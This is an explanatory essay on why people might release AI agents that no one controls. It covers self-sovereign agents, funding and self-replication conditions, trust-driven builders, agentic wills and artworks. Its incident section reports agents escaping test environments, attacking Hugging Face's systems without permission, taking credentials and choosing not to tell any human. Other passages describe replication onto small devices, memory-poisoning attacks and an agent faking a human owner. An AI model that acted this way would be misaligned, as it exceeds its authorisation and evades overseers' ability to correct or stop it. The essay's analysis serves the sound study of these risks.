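# Why People Might Deliberately Release AI Agents That No One Controls

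## What an ownerless AI agent is and what releasing one involves

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a rented server, so that it can plan and carry out actions over time. For most agents, a person or company pays for the computing, sets the task and can switch the agent off. An ownerless agent is one that no person or organisation can direct or shut down, regardless of who launched it. It keeps running, pays its own bills and chooses its own actions.

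Such an agent could come about by accident, or someone could release one on purpose. The releaser is the person or group that launches an agent and deliberately gives up control of it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, suggest that developers could do this to make money, or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the end of October 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow" (quoted by Hermes, 2026, in *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written blog post about the report).

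An agent is "ownerless" here if no one controls it. A court might well decide that the releaser still legally owns the agent or owes damages for what it does, but the agent is ownerless if the releaser cannot stop it. Ownerlessness is also a matter of degree. Enough hosting companies and police forces acting together could probably remove almost any program from the internet, so "nobody can shut it down" means in practice that no single party can do so using its ordinary powers.

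### Release, escape, theft and abandonment

Someone releases an agent when they launch it and knowingly give up the means of directing and stopping it. An agent can also end up outside its proper owner's control in several other ways, which raise different questions.

An agent escapes when it leaves the limits its operator set without the operator wanting it to. CNAS opens its summary with several escapes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reported that agents had got out of the environments built to contain them during tests of their cybersecurity skills. An escape may have a technical cause or result from how the company trained the model, but nobody chose to release the agent, so there is no releaser's motive to explain.

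Theft moves control from one person to another. If someone steals a company's model and builds an agent on it, the thief is that agent's owner. The thief may later release it.

Abandoned agents are harder to classify. Qu and colleagues note that a self-funding agent could carry on "even if its human operator loses interest or disappears". An operator who has forgotten about an agent but still has the password could stop it, so the agent is neglected but not yet ownerless. If the operator dies and the password is lost, the agent becomes ownerless without anyone deciding that it should. A person who builds an agent to outlast their interest and then destroys the password has released it. An outside observer might not be able to tell these cases apart.

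An agent that appears ownerless may still have someone secretly steering it. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, an account of a workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology, warns of a "traceability crisis". Logging and authentication systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action, but agents now work across many tools and platforms with no stable identity or clear affiliation. An investigator's failure to find an owner therefore does not prove that there is none.

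### Ownerless and rogue

An AI agent that no one can stop is ownerless, but it isn't necessarily rogue, because "rogue" describes how an agent behaves. A rogue agent may also still have someone who can stop it. People often blur this distinction by calling any agent outside human control "rogue".

An ownerless agent could be well behaved. It could design posters, sell them at a fair price, pay for its server and break no law. It would answer to nobody, but its customers might never have reason to complain.

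Most of the agents that caused alarm in 2026 had owners but misbehaved. The best known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the transcripts, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises what it found. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and one agent declined to take part in the attack. Yet an automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents whose reasoning raised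 the possibility of telling a human. One of them dismissed the idea with the words "We can notify? No user", and none of them told anyone.

These agents had a user in the relevant sense, since they belonged to OpenAI and were doing a task it had set them. According to Hermes, they took passwords and access keys. Hermes does not list the models' own weights, the numbers an agent would need to take with it to run elsewhere on its own.

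Other incidents from the same summer follow the pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents and traced 17 of them to Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). Together, that report and a disclosure by OpenAI on 4 August describe a reused access token, a misconfigured test environment and an attempted attack on a software supply chain through fake identities. METR also studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, it concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside the companies that made them. Such a deployment is a borderline case of an ownerless agent, because nobody directs it while it goes unnoticed, but the company could shut it down as soon as it found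 out.

Some critics would drop the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but tends to obscure what went wrong. The complaint is partly fair, since "rogue" suggests defiance where there may only have been a badly sealed test environment. Whether an agent is "ownerless" depends on who could turn it off, so the term can be applied without a theory of what goes on inside the agent.

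### Four properties and four levels

Researchers describe a closely related idea, the self-sovereign agent, which funds, copies and adapts itself without continuing human involvement. Qu and colleagues give the fullest definition, based on four properties.

- Operational independence: the agent carries out tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without a human overseeing it in real time.
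- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down alone.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working when its surroundings change.

Agents acquire these abilities gradually, and Qu and colleagues divide the process into four levels. Each level adds an ability and makes the agent harder to stop.

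| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools, on accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and cover its costs | Shut down the one running instance, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up new copies elsewhere and carry on from there | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
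| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo bad ones | Keep up with an agent that changes tactics in response |

At Level 4 Qu and colleagues speak of "launch-and-detach": the agent's continued running no longer depends on what its developer intends.

The levels measure ability, so a Level 4 agent can still have an owner. For example, a developer who shares a wallet with the agent can stop it by withdrawing the money it needs to run. An agent also doesn't have to reach Level 4 to be ownerless. If a simple program has a year's funds and runs where nobody can alter it, nobody can direct it until the money runs out, even if it never copies itself or learns anything.

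According to Hermes, CNAS instead classifies agents outside human control by their goals. A *persistent* agent pursues a fixed, closed-ended goal, while a *sovereign* agent pursues what CNAS calls "open-ended, evolving survival". In the CNAS report, an agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and revise its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds the ability to acquire resources, grow a distributed population, coordinate agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hermes classes the summer's escapes as persistent because the agents were still trying to finish a task.

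The difference matters for motive because many releasers would want an agent that sticks to the purpose they gave it, and one that rewrites its own directives may drop that purpose. Under the CNAS definition, such a releaser would be aiming for a persistent agent and would get a sovereign one only through misjudgement or indifference. Qu and colleagues' definition is less strict, requiring the agent to adapt its methods but allowing its goal to stay as the developer set it. An ownerless agent may keep its original directives or rewrite them.

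### The two conditions for lasting

Two inequalities in *Self-Sovereign Agent* say when an agent could keep going by itself. The condition for Level 2 is about money. Over some period, say a week, the revenue an agent can expect must at least equal what it costs to run:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here R is revenue and E[R] is its expected value, the average over good and bad weeks. C_op is the total operating cost, which includes the cost of running the AI model (C_inf), of outside tools and services (C_tool), of rented computers and storage (C_cloud), of transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments (C_tx), and of failed attempts that the agent has to repeat (C_retry).

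Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which an agent earns $5 online, for instance by designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs. That leaves $4.25 for reserves or another copy. These figures illustrate the loop and are not measurements. The word "expected" matters because some attempts may earn nothing. If each attempt at a poster costs $0.75, the agent breaks even when 15% of its posters sell, because 15% of $5 is $0.75. Below that rate, it gradually runs out of money.

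The March and April 2026 versions of Qu and colleagues' paper differ on whether real agents can support themselves. In March, they wrote that agents already earn enough on a range of benchmark tasks to cover their model, cloud and storage costs, but that it was uncertain whether they could do so continuously in an open market. In April, they found limited evidence that agents can support themselves over extended periods, and cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. An agent with that success rate could not cover its costs at the poster agent's prices. But the 2.5% figure comes from 2025 and is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

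Other numbers in the paper suggest a narrow profit margin. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The April version mentions a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week without a break. At that rate, the blogging agent would earn about $32 more than the model costs to run, before any other expenses. It would also have to keep earning, but online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts, and profitable work runs out. Strangers can also trick an agent into sending them its money, and an ownerless agent has no one to report the loss to a bank.

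The condition for Level 3 is a race between copying and removal:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which hosts, defenders or breakdowns remove them. While the left side is larger, the lineage survives even though any given copy may not. Qu and colleagues describe this as persistence passing from the instance to the lineage. Each copy must also meet the money condition or be funded by other copies, so a lineage whose members all lose money will eventually die out, even if it grows quickly.

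### What the releaser hands over

An AI agent needs a model, money and a computer to run on. Anyone who can withdraw one of these has some control over the agent. Giving up control therefore takes more than abandoning it, and three existing technologies make it possible to weaken each form of control.

The first is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds. An agent built on a closed model has to send its requests to the company that runs the model, and the company can refuse them. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't depend on such a company, but it is somewhat less capable because the best open models trail the best closed ones. Publishing weights doesn't by itself release an agent, since the weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and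 whoever runs them controls the result.

An ownerless agent can keep its money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs by fixed rules and can hold funds. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single bank can freeze the account. The contract's author can include a power to change the rules or reclaim the money, and whether the author did so is much of the difference between a real release and an apparent one. A cryptographic wallet is simpler than a contract, and anyone who has its secret key can use it without proving their identity.

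The machine is the hardest of the three to put beyond anyone's control, because every computer is in a building that someone owns. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. An agent running inside one can keep a secret key from the hardware's owners. They can still switch the machine off, so the agent needs copies elsewhere to survive a shutdown.

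Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), which shares its title with the CNAS report, bases its whole account on infrastructure of this sort. It defines agentic sovereignty as an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources in a way that nobody can override, and attributes that capacity to the systems the agent runs on. An agent therefore need not be clever to be beyond anyone's control, so long as the rules around it leave no one able to override it. A releaser with modest skills can more easily create such an agent than the kind Qu and colleagues describe, which evades shutdown by earning money, copying itself and adapting.

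### What agents could do by late 2026

People worried about AI agents copying themselves before agents were able to do so. In 2024, when the question was still largely a matter of threat modelling, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the steps an agent would need to complete: acquiring resources, obtaining model weights, copying itself onto new computers and staying there. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the steps and were improving fast.

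That finding is now out of date, because in May 2026 researchers reported models copying themselves between test computers. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were unimpressed, mainly because a large model and its supporting software take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored company network would attract attention. The experts were more worried about human attackers using AI.

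One of two ways around the size problem is for the agent to spread without copying the model. The essay *Personality self-replicators* notes that agents such as OpenClaw, which run on open-source software and call on an outside model for their thinking, consist of a small set of text files. Such an agent can spread by copying only those files, but it depends on the outside model, and whoever supplies that model can cut it off.

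The other way is to use a smaller model. The most direct evidence so far is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman examined whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, the larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match these models by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that working replicators might follow soon after.

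These replicators would be slow, with a doubling time of days, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off. If the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody interferes, defenders have to remove about a fifth of them every day to hold the number steady. That would be hard to do with devices that sit forgotten behind televisions. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to harden systems but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

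Critics replied within days. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records their objections that the experiments were simplified, that the model in charge ran on a computer elsewhere, and that the tests therefore did not show self-replication. The objection about the controlling model is the stronger one, because someone can still stop such a replicator at the server where that model runs. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the simplification, and their claim is a forecast, based on partial results, of what small models will probably manage within months.

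CNAS writes, in a report quoted by Hermes, that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The policy writer Dean Ball goes further in *On the loose* and calls self-sovereign AI inevitable. He thinks a ban on open-weight models would not prevent it, that people might even want more such models for their own defence, and that the right response is partly to fight these agents and partly to learn to live alongside them. The tests don't support a claim as strong as "inevitable", because they provide much more evidence about whether agents can copy themselves than about whether they can earn money. An agent that can spread but cannot pay for computing has to run on stolen computing.

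Nearly all of this evidence also concerns agents that escape and spread without help, which is harder than being released. An escaping agent has to obtain its own weights, find a machine and get money, possibly while its owner tries to stop it. A releaser can provide all three. The objection about moving hundreds of gigabytes across a guarded network does not apply if the releaser downloads an open-weight model onto a rented server and pays for the first few months in advance. Deliberate release therefore requires a less capable AI than escape does. But the releaser cannot provide for the agent after the initial money runs out and hosts begin to object, and the two conditions then apply to it as they would to any other agent.

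### Three questions for every motive

People ordinarily have reason to keep control of an agent. Once they release it, they can no longer correct its mistakes, give it a new task, take back its money or stop it if it starts doing harm, and they may still be liable for whatever it does. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements which send some of an agent's earnings to its developer will probably appear before fully independent agents, because developers have an interest in such arrangements.

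An explanation of why someone would release an ownerless agent has to show why they would give up control, not just that they want something a capable agent could get for them. Many people want such things, and most would do better with an agent they could steer. The control question is whether an agent nobody controls would serve the releaser's aim better than one the releaser controls. Sometimes it would, because the loss of control is useful to the releaser or is itself the goal. When it would not, someone who releases one anyway must be mistaken about their own interests or indifferent to what happens next.

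It also matters what people with this motive have already done. Declarations are easy to make, and online communities produce many of them. Someone who has put money or a working system beyond their own control has given much better evidence, even if the system was crude and had no AI in it. A motive that people have long talked about but never tried to act on deserves somewhat less weight, though the reduction should be smaller now than before 2026, when the tools hardly existed.

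Whether such people have the skill and money to make a capable agent depends on what they want from it. Someone who needs an agent to run for only a month can pay for that month. An agent meant to keep running after its releaser dies has to earn more than it spends in a changing market, with no one to repair it when it fails.

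## Builders who give up control so that others will trust the agent

For builders whose agents hold other people's money or make promises to strangers, giving up control is a selling point, though most releasers would consider it a drawback. Users value these agents more because their makers cannot take the money or change the rules.

Giving up control to earn trust is a form of credible commitment. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when others believe its maker will follow through. The paper predicts that people will build AI systems that can make such commitments. It adds that agents might themselves serve as commitment devices, because they can carry out promises with complicated conditions that would be hard to spell out in an ordinary contract.

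Anyone dealing with an agent has a particular need for assurance that it will keep to a deal. As *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out, nobody can sue an agent or make it testify, and it faces no real penalty for breaking a contract except termination. The paper's remedy is a smart contract that holds the payment. If one agent hires another to do some computing, the first deposits the fee, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract pays out. The agents then have to trust the contract's code instead of each other, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can rewrite that code.

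### A fund with an override, and without one

Suppose a developer launches an agent that invests other people's money. Depositors put in $1 million and the developer charges 2% a year, or $20,000. The developer keeps an override, a key that can withdraw the money or change the agent's trading rules.

A depositor expects the agent's fund to earn 8% over the year and could get 4% from a bank. If p is the chance that someone uses the override to empty the fund during that year, a dollar in the fund will be worth (1 − p) × 1.08 on average at the end of the year, against 1.04 in the bank. The fund is therefore the better choice only if p is below about 3.7%. A stranger can't check whether the developer is honest, and anyone who steals the key or threatens the person holding it could also use the override.

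Suppose the developer moves the money into a smart contract that lets the agent trade, lets depositors withdraw their own shares and gives nobody else any power. The chance of theft through the override falls from p to zero, but there is now a chance, q, that the agent ruins the fund through a mistake the developer would have caught. If depositors would lose everything in either case, they are better off without the override when q is smaller than p.

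Giving up the override also helps honest developers stand out. A dishonest developer has much more reason to refuse, because they would lose the chance to steal $1 million, while an honest one loses the ability to fix mistakes but keeps the fee, which will grow if more people deposit.

However, this override lets the developer both take depositors' money and halt the agent, and a developer could separate these powers. Depositors fear losing their money, so they have much less to fear from a key that can only halt the agent and refund everybody. An agent with such a key isn't ownerless. A developer has reason to give up that key too only if users fear the halt itself, for instance because a government might order the developer to stop payments to a group it dislikes.

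*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes another way to win trust without making an agent unstoppable. Software called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. For each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the agreed terms, and a small program checks the proof. If the check fails, the Airlock blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The terms hold even if someone has hijacked the agent. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's code and the tools' descriptions of the world, but not the agent or each other. Such terms could stop a fund's agent from sending money to its maker, but they could not ensure that it invests well.

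### Why a promise not to interfere is not enough

Some builders think it is worthless for a developer to keep an override and promise never to use it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains why. In October 2024, the company and a team from Flashbots, a blockchain research firm, put an agent called TEE_HEE on the social network X with its own account and cryptocurrency wallet. They complained that with earlier agents, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal, nobody could tell whether a human was making the decisions. People can't deliberately forget a password or prove that they have forgotten one. A developer who has seen the agent's password therefore can't show that they are leaving it alone, and followers can't detect any interference.

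The builders had sealed hardware create the passwords, so that no human ever saw them. The hardware also issued a signed certificate of the code it was running, which outsiders could compare with the published source. The builders wrote that an agent that can't offer such a certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet".

The builders kept some control. They could switch off the one machine the program ran on at any time, and after seven days the program would reveal the passwords to its administrator. Until then, they could not speak as the agent, which was enough to prove that it was not their puppet.

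### What builders told interviewers

The fullest evidence on this motive comes from *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, which run on blockchains and sealed hardware so that no single party controls them. Hu, Liu and Rong emailed known developers, then asked interviewees to suggest others. Most of the thirteen were developers or founders at companies that sell decentralised computing or build blockchain products. They also interviewed two researchers, a manager at a decentralised-finance company and the co-founder of an investment firm.

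Each interview was an audio call of 60 to 90 minutes. Hu and colleagues added transcripts of ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts. One researcher drafted codes from the study's questions and three of the transcripts, then discussed them with the team. The same researcher coded the remaining transcripts while the others reviewed the work. The team grouped similar codes into themes.

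The interviewees disagreed about what a decentralised agent is. Several described an agent that runs without human intervention once deployed and that nobody can easily edit. One objected that in practice the AI models and the logic that connects them are not on the blockchain, and that the agents interact on centralised platforms.

Hu and colleagues identified trust as the main motive. Some of this was trust in machines over people, with one developer saying that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that people trust an agent in financial markets because it holds the keys itself, so no insider can suddenly sell off its tokens. Some interviewees trusted the hardware and cryptography, which they saw as the only way to assure depositors that an agent has no back door. Others distrusted companies and other centralised systems because whoever runs them can change them.

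Interviewees and speakers also named practical benefits, though none of them requires an ownerless agent. An agent can keep carrying out a group's policy as members come and go, and, as one app creator put it, "No one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction." Votes and payments on a blockchain are visible to everyone, which should make bribery and collusion harder. One speaker described DeepGov, a project in which AI "politicians" help decide who receives funding, and anyone can inspect their settings and rerun their predictions. But an agent with an owner can also work overnight and publish its accounts, and humans still make the final decisions in DeepGov.

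The same people admitted to serious problems:

- It is very hard to put a kill switch in sealed hardware unless the builder planned for one, and hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start again.
- Nobody can punish an agent, and the law does not settle who answers for it. One developer's team had not launched the coin associated with its agent, but believed it was legally responsible because it kept the agent running.
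- Outsiders can plant false memories. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents breed new agents, people flooded one agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it believed that it owned the token.
- On one app, agents published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

The developer who worried about liability compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully anticipated many of the problems before deployment.

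Interviews with thirteen insiders, many of them recruited through one another, can show that a motive exists and how people with it reason, but not how common it is. The interview guide asked directly what role trust and privacy played in the decision to deploy, so it's no surprise that trust came up so often. Most interviewees worked for businesses that sell this technology or something built on it, and trust is a better sales pitch than the chance that a token will rise in price. Hu and colleagues cite a total market value of $10 billion for such agents in December 2024, and one interviewee said that crypto users treat the money they put into an agent as a game token and don't much care if they lose it. Customers with that attitude aren't paying for safety. The admissions are more convincing than the stated motives because the builders had little to gain by making them.

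Even the enthusiasts wanted some control. One developer said proudly that his team could not get into its own agent's email or Twitter account. But he also said, "I need ultimate control over everything running inside the agent", and described how a single key, a group of keyholders or a vote could govern updates. If a group can update an agent by vote, the group still has some control over it even though its maker has given up control.

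### An unreliable agent that no one can stop

Hu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that sealing an agent off from its maker also preserves its faults. Language models invent facts, make errors and are easy to manipulate, and the infrastructure that keeps out a dishonest developer also keeps out an honest one who wants to fix something. In the fund example, the objection is that q may well be larger than p.

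Better infrastructure does not solve this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states, "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." Sealed hardware can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that the answer was any good, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026). The survey also describes attacks on agents built with ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents, in which small changes to an agent's memory led it to make payments that nobody had authorised. Sealed hardware stops the machine's owner from tampering with the memory, but it can't detect a lie posted on a genuine social network. A fund without an override is safe from its maker, but other people can still attack it, and nobody can step in if they start to empty it.

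Models have improved a lot since Hu and colleagues did their interviews, so they should make fewer simple mistakes. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were highly capable and knew they had no permission.

Builders reply that insiders steal, take bribes and betray their investors, so a machine that occasionally makes mistakes may still be safer. That is plausible where fraud is common, as it is in parts of the cryptocurrency market, but much less so where courts and auditors are effective. Builders also reply that they can add safeguards without handing power back to one person. Spore.fun's builders added a rule that an agent stops running if its market value falls for two weeks. One interviewee wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another suggested a group that could freeze an agent or approve its upgrades.

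An automatic rule leaves nobody in control, but it only catches failures that someone thought of in advance. An agent that defrauds outsiders while its own token rises would pass the Spore.fun test. Human counsellors can deal with surprises, but then they control the agent and users have to trust them. Hu and colleagues accept that a kill switch controlled by humans defeats the purpose. Five counsellors may be easier to trust than one developer, so this could be a good arrangement, but the agent is no longer ownerless.

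The comparison of p and q counts only the losses of depositors, who chose to take part, and leaves out harm to anyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make commitments can also prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and enable extortion and brinkmanship. An agent's threats, like its promises, are more credible when its maker can't call it off.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is one of the best-known critics. In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced an agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin replied that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He argued that such agents now produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that as AI becomes more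 powerful they will raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. Buterin is not hostile to combining AI with blockchains. At the summit that Hu and colleagues studied, he described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

### A wallet does not make an agent unstoppable

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" by itself. Allen and colleagues argue that this claim confuses two meanings of the word. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.

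A system's intelligence doesn't determine how hard it is to shut down. An administrator can shut down a very intelligent coding agent in a second, while nobody may be able to stop a simple smart contract that pays out on a fixed date. Giving an agent a wallet doesn't make it more intelligent or harder to shut down. It lets the agent pay for things without asking a human each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Ordinary financial systems can provide that too, but blockchain payments have the advantage that no intermediary can easily block them.

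Many of the agents marketed as self-sovereign failed this test. Several of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said people could stop an agent by cutting off its data feeds or its access to outside services, and one thought most agents would collapse if this happened. TEE_HEE had sole control of its wallet, but it ran on a single machine and sent its prompts to a model through an outside company.

The distinction also suggests a better design for the fund. Depositors need the contract that holds their money to be unstoppable, but the agent that chooses what the contract buys can be an ordinary program on a server. If someone switches the agent off, trading stops and the depositors can withdraw their shares. A builder who only wants to be trusted with money can get most of that trust this way, and so has little reason to release an ownerless agent.

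Builders who still want an agent that no one controls are well placed to make one. They know how to use sealed hardware and smart contracts, and some of them run the companies that rent out decentralised computing. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the threats that could come from combining AI with cryptocurrency.

### Agents meant to outlive their makers

Giving up control is a smaller sacrifice when the releaser is about to lose it anyway. A dying person who wants their wishes carried out can rely on relatives, lawyers and trustees, or could in principle leave behind an agent that none of these people can overrule. Two design papers from August 2026, both co-written by Botao Amber Hu of the interview study, explore this idea. Both are openly speculative, and neither reports an agent acting for a dead person.

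In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine an "agentic will", in which a living person writes instructions and sets aside money. Once witnesses confirm the person's death, the instructions become permanent and an agent starts to carry them out. The agent may switch to newer AI models but may not change the will. It spends only the income from its endowment, so it could keep running without finding customers. Running one model for a year costs $8,760 at the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite. An endowment earning 4% would need about $219,000 to cover that, before any other expenses, and many people leave larger estates.

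Hu and Long built a website where people draft such a will in a long interview with an AI and then test it in a simulation. The site never activates the wills. The early results are a handful of individual requests. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever, saying, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." Another, from a Chinese family that venerates its ancestors, imagined grandchildren sending cryptocurrency as an offering, which the agent would spend on its own upkeep. Some Buddhist participants wanted an agent that would keep giving to charity to benefit their future lives, and a Christian participant asked whether an agent's good deeds could still atone for past wrongs.

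Hu and Long deliberately presented the project as an afterlife service, so these answers show what people say when an interviewer offers them one. They don't show that anyone would pay for it. A foundation or a reliable company could also carry out most of the requests, so an ownerless agent is better only for someone who expects the living to disobey their instructions.

Sometimes the living should disobey the wishes of the dead. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent would have burned it. The law has long limited how far the dead can bind the living, partly through rules on how long a trust may last, and Hu and Long call trust in human executors a "safety valve" that their own design removes. They restore some of it by letting people specify in their wills a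 way to end the agent, such as a court's statement or a vote by descendants, but an agent that can be ended this way is not fully ownerless. The design also creates a new danger, because money that an agent receives when someone dies can give others a reason to kill that person.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider agents that become ownerless by accident, when an owner who deployed them to earn money dies or loses the keys. Nobody monitors or corrects such an agent, and over the years the market favours whatever behaviour pays its bills, so it gradually drifts from its owner's original purpose. They call such agents "feral". Their argument is also a warning to anyone tempted by an agentic will, because the agent can change and stop following its author's intentions even if the text of the will is permanent.

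As a remedy, they wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then attacked the standard, using language models to play both sides. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invents a human owner and inherits itself. Someone who deliberately wanted to leave an agent without an heir would not need to do any of this, because compliance is voluntary and they could use software that ignores the standard.

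## Artists who make works that own themselves

In 2009, the artist Caleb Larsen built a sculpture that keeps putting itself up for sale, years before anyone could connect a language model to a wallet. Artists have since made other works that supposedly act on their own or fund themselves: a shopping bot, mechanical plants, a plan for a self-owning forest and two AI characters. Blockchain developers give up control to reassure customers, but an artist might do so to question who can own property or count as an author, to let an audience watch a machine act alone, or to get attention.

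Artists may be able to achieve all of these purposes with staged autonomy, where a work appears to run by itself but somebody could still stop it. They have an artistic reason to release an ownerless agent only if their idea requires real autonomy, meaning that nobody could stop the work.

### A box that sells itself

Larsen's *A Tool to Deceive and Slaughter* is an eight-inch black acrylic cube with a computer inside. According to Make's *Caleb Larsen's A Tool to Deceive and Slaughter*, the cube contacts a server every ten minutes to check whether it is for sale on eBay. If its last auction has ended, it starts a new one, and the current owner has to send the cube to whoever buys it.

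ArtsJournal (2010) reported that the first buyer paid $6,350. Larsen kept that money and told WNYC Studios that he would also receive 15% of any increase in price at later sales. The idea began as a joke with a friend who ran an online moped-parts shop and was tired of listing goods. Larsen was then finishing graduate school with a lot of debt and wanted to make some money. Damien Hirst had just sold more than $200 million of art on the weekend that Wall Street started to crash. Larsen also liked that the cube was a poor investment, because someone could always buy it from its owner.

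Anyone who has the cube can stop it by pulling out a cable, and only a contract with Larsen discourages this. Under the contract, an unplugged cube stops being a work of art and becomes "a collection of parts", which presumably sells for less. Larsen is also responsible for maintaining the hardware and software. The cube therefore always has an owner and a caretaker but, unusually, the owner can't take it off the market.

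### A shopping bot and a Swiss prosecutor

In 2014, the duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, made *Random Darknet Shopper*, a bot that shopped on the darknet, a part of the internet where buyers and sellers can stay anonymous. They describe the set-up in Right Click Save's *The Art of Hacking Surveillance Systems* (2026). They took $1,200 from the budget of an exhibition in St Gallen, Switzerland, and divided it into twelve weekly sums of $100 in bitcoin. Each week the bot, running on a laptop on the gallery wall, bought one random item, and the seller posted it to the gallery, which displayed it.

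The bot first bought a set of fire-brigade master keys for about $30. It later bought a fake scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills, which cost $48 according to Vice.

Smoljo said in Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity* that they wanted "a piece of art which is out of our control" and has its own money. Edward Snowden's leaks had recently shown how much internet traffic governments were watching, and the pair wondered how strangers come to trust each other on networks built for anonymity. They also wanted to ask who is responsible when a bot does something its makers could not predict. They were also open to publicity. When people suggested that the artists had called the police themselves for the sake of the story, Smoljo said that would have been intelligent, but they hadn't thought of it.

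The public prosecutor's office seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed. According to Sophos (2015), the office said it wanted to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger anyone. Three months later, it returned everything except the pills and dropped the case. Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021) explains that the prosecutor thought the public interest in the work's questions justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs. The technology writer Revilla quotes more practical reasons from Thomas Hansjakob, who spoke for the St Gallen authorities. Hansjakob said the pills had been safe in the exhibition, where nobody could take them, and the artists never meant to sell or swallow them.

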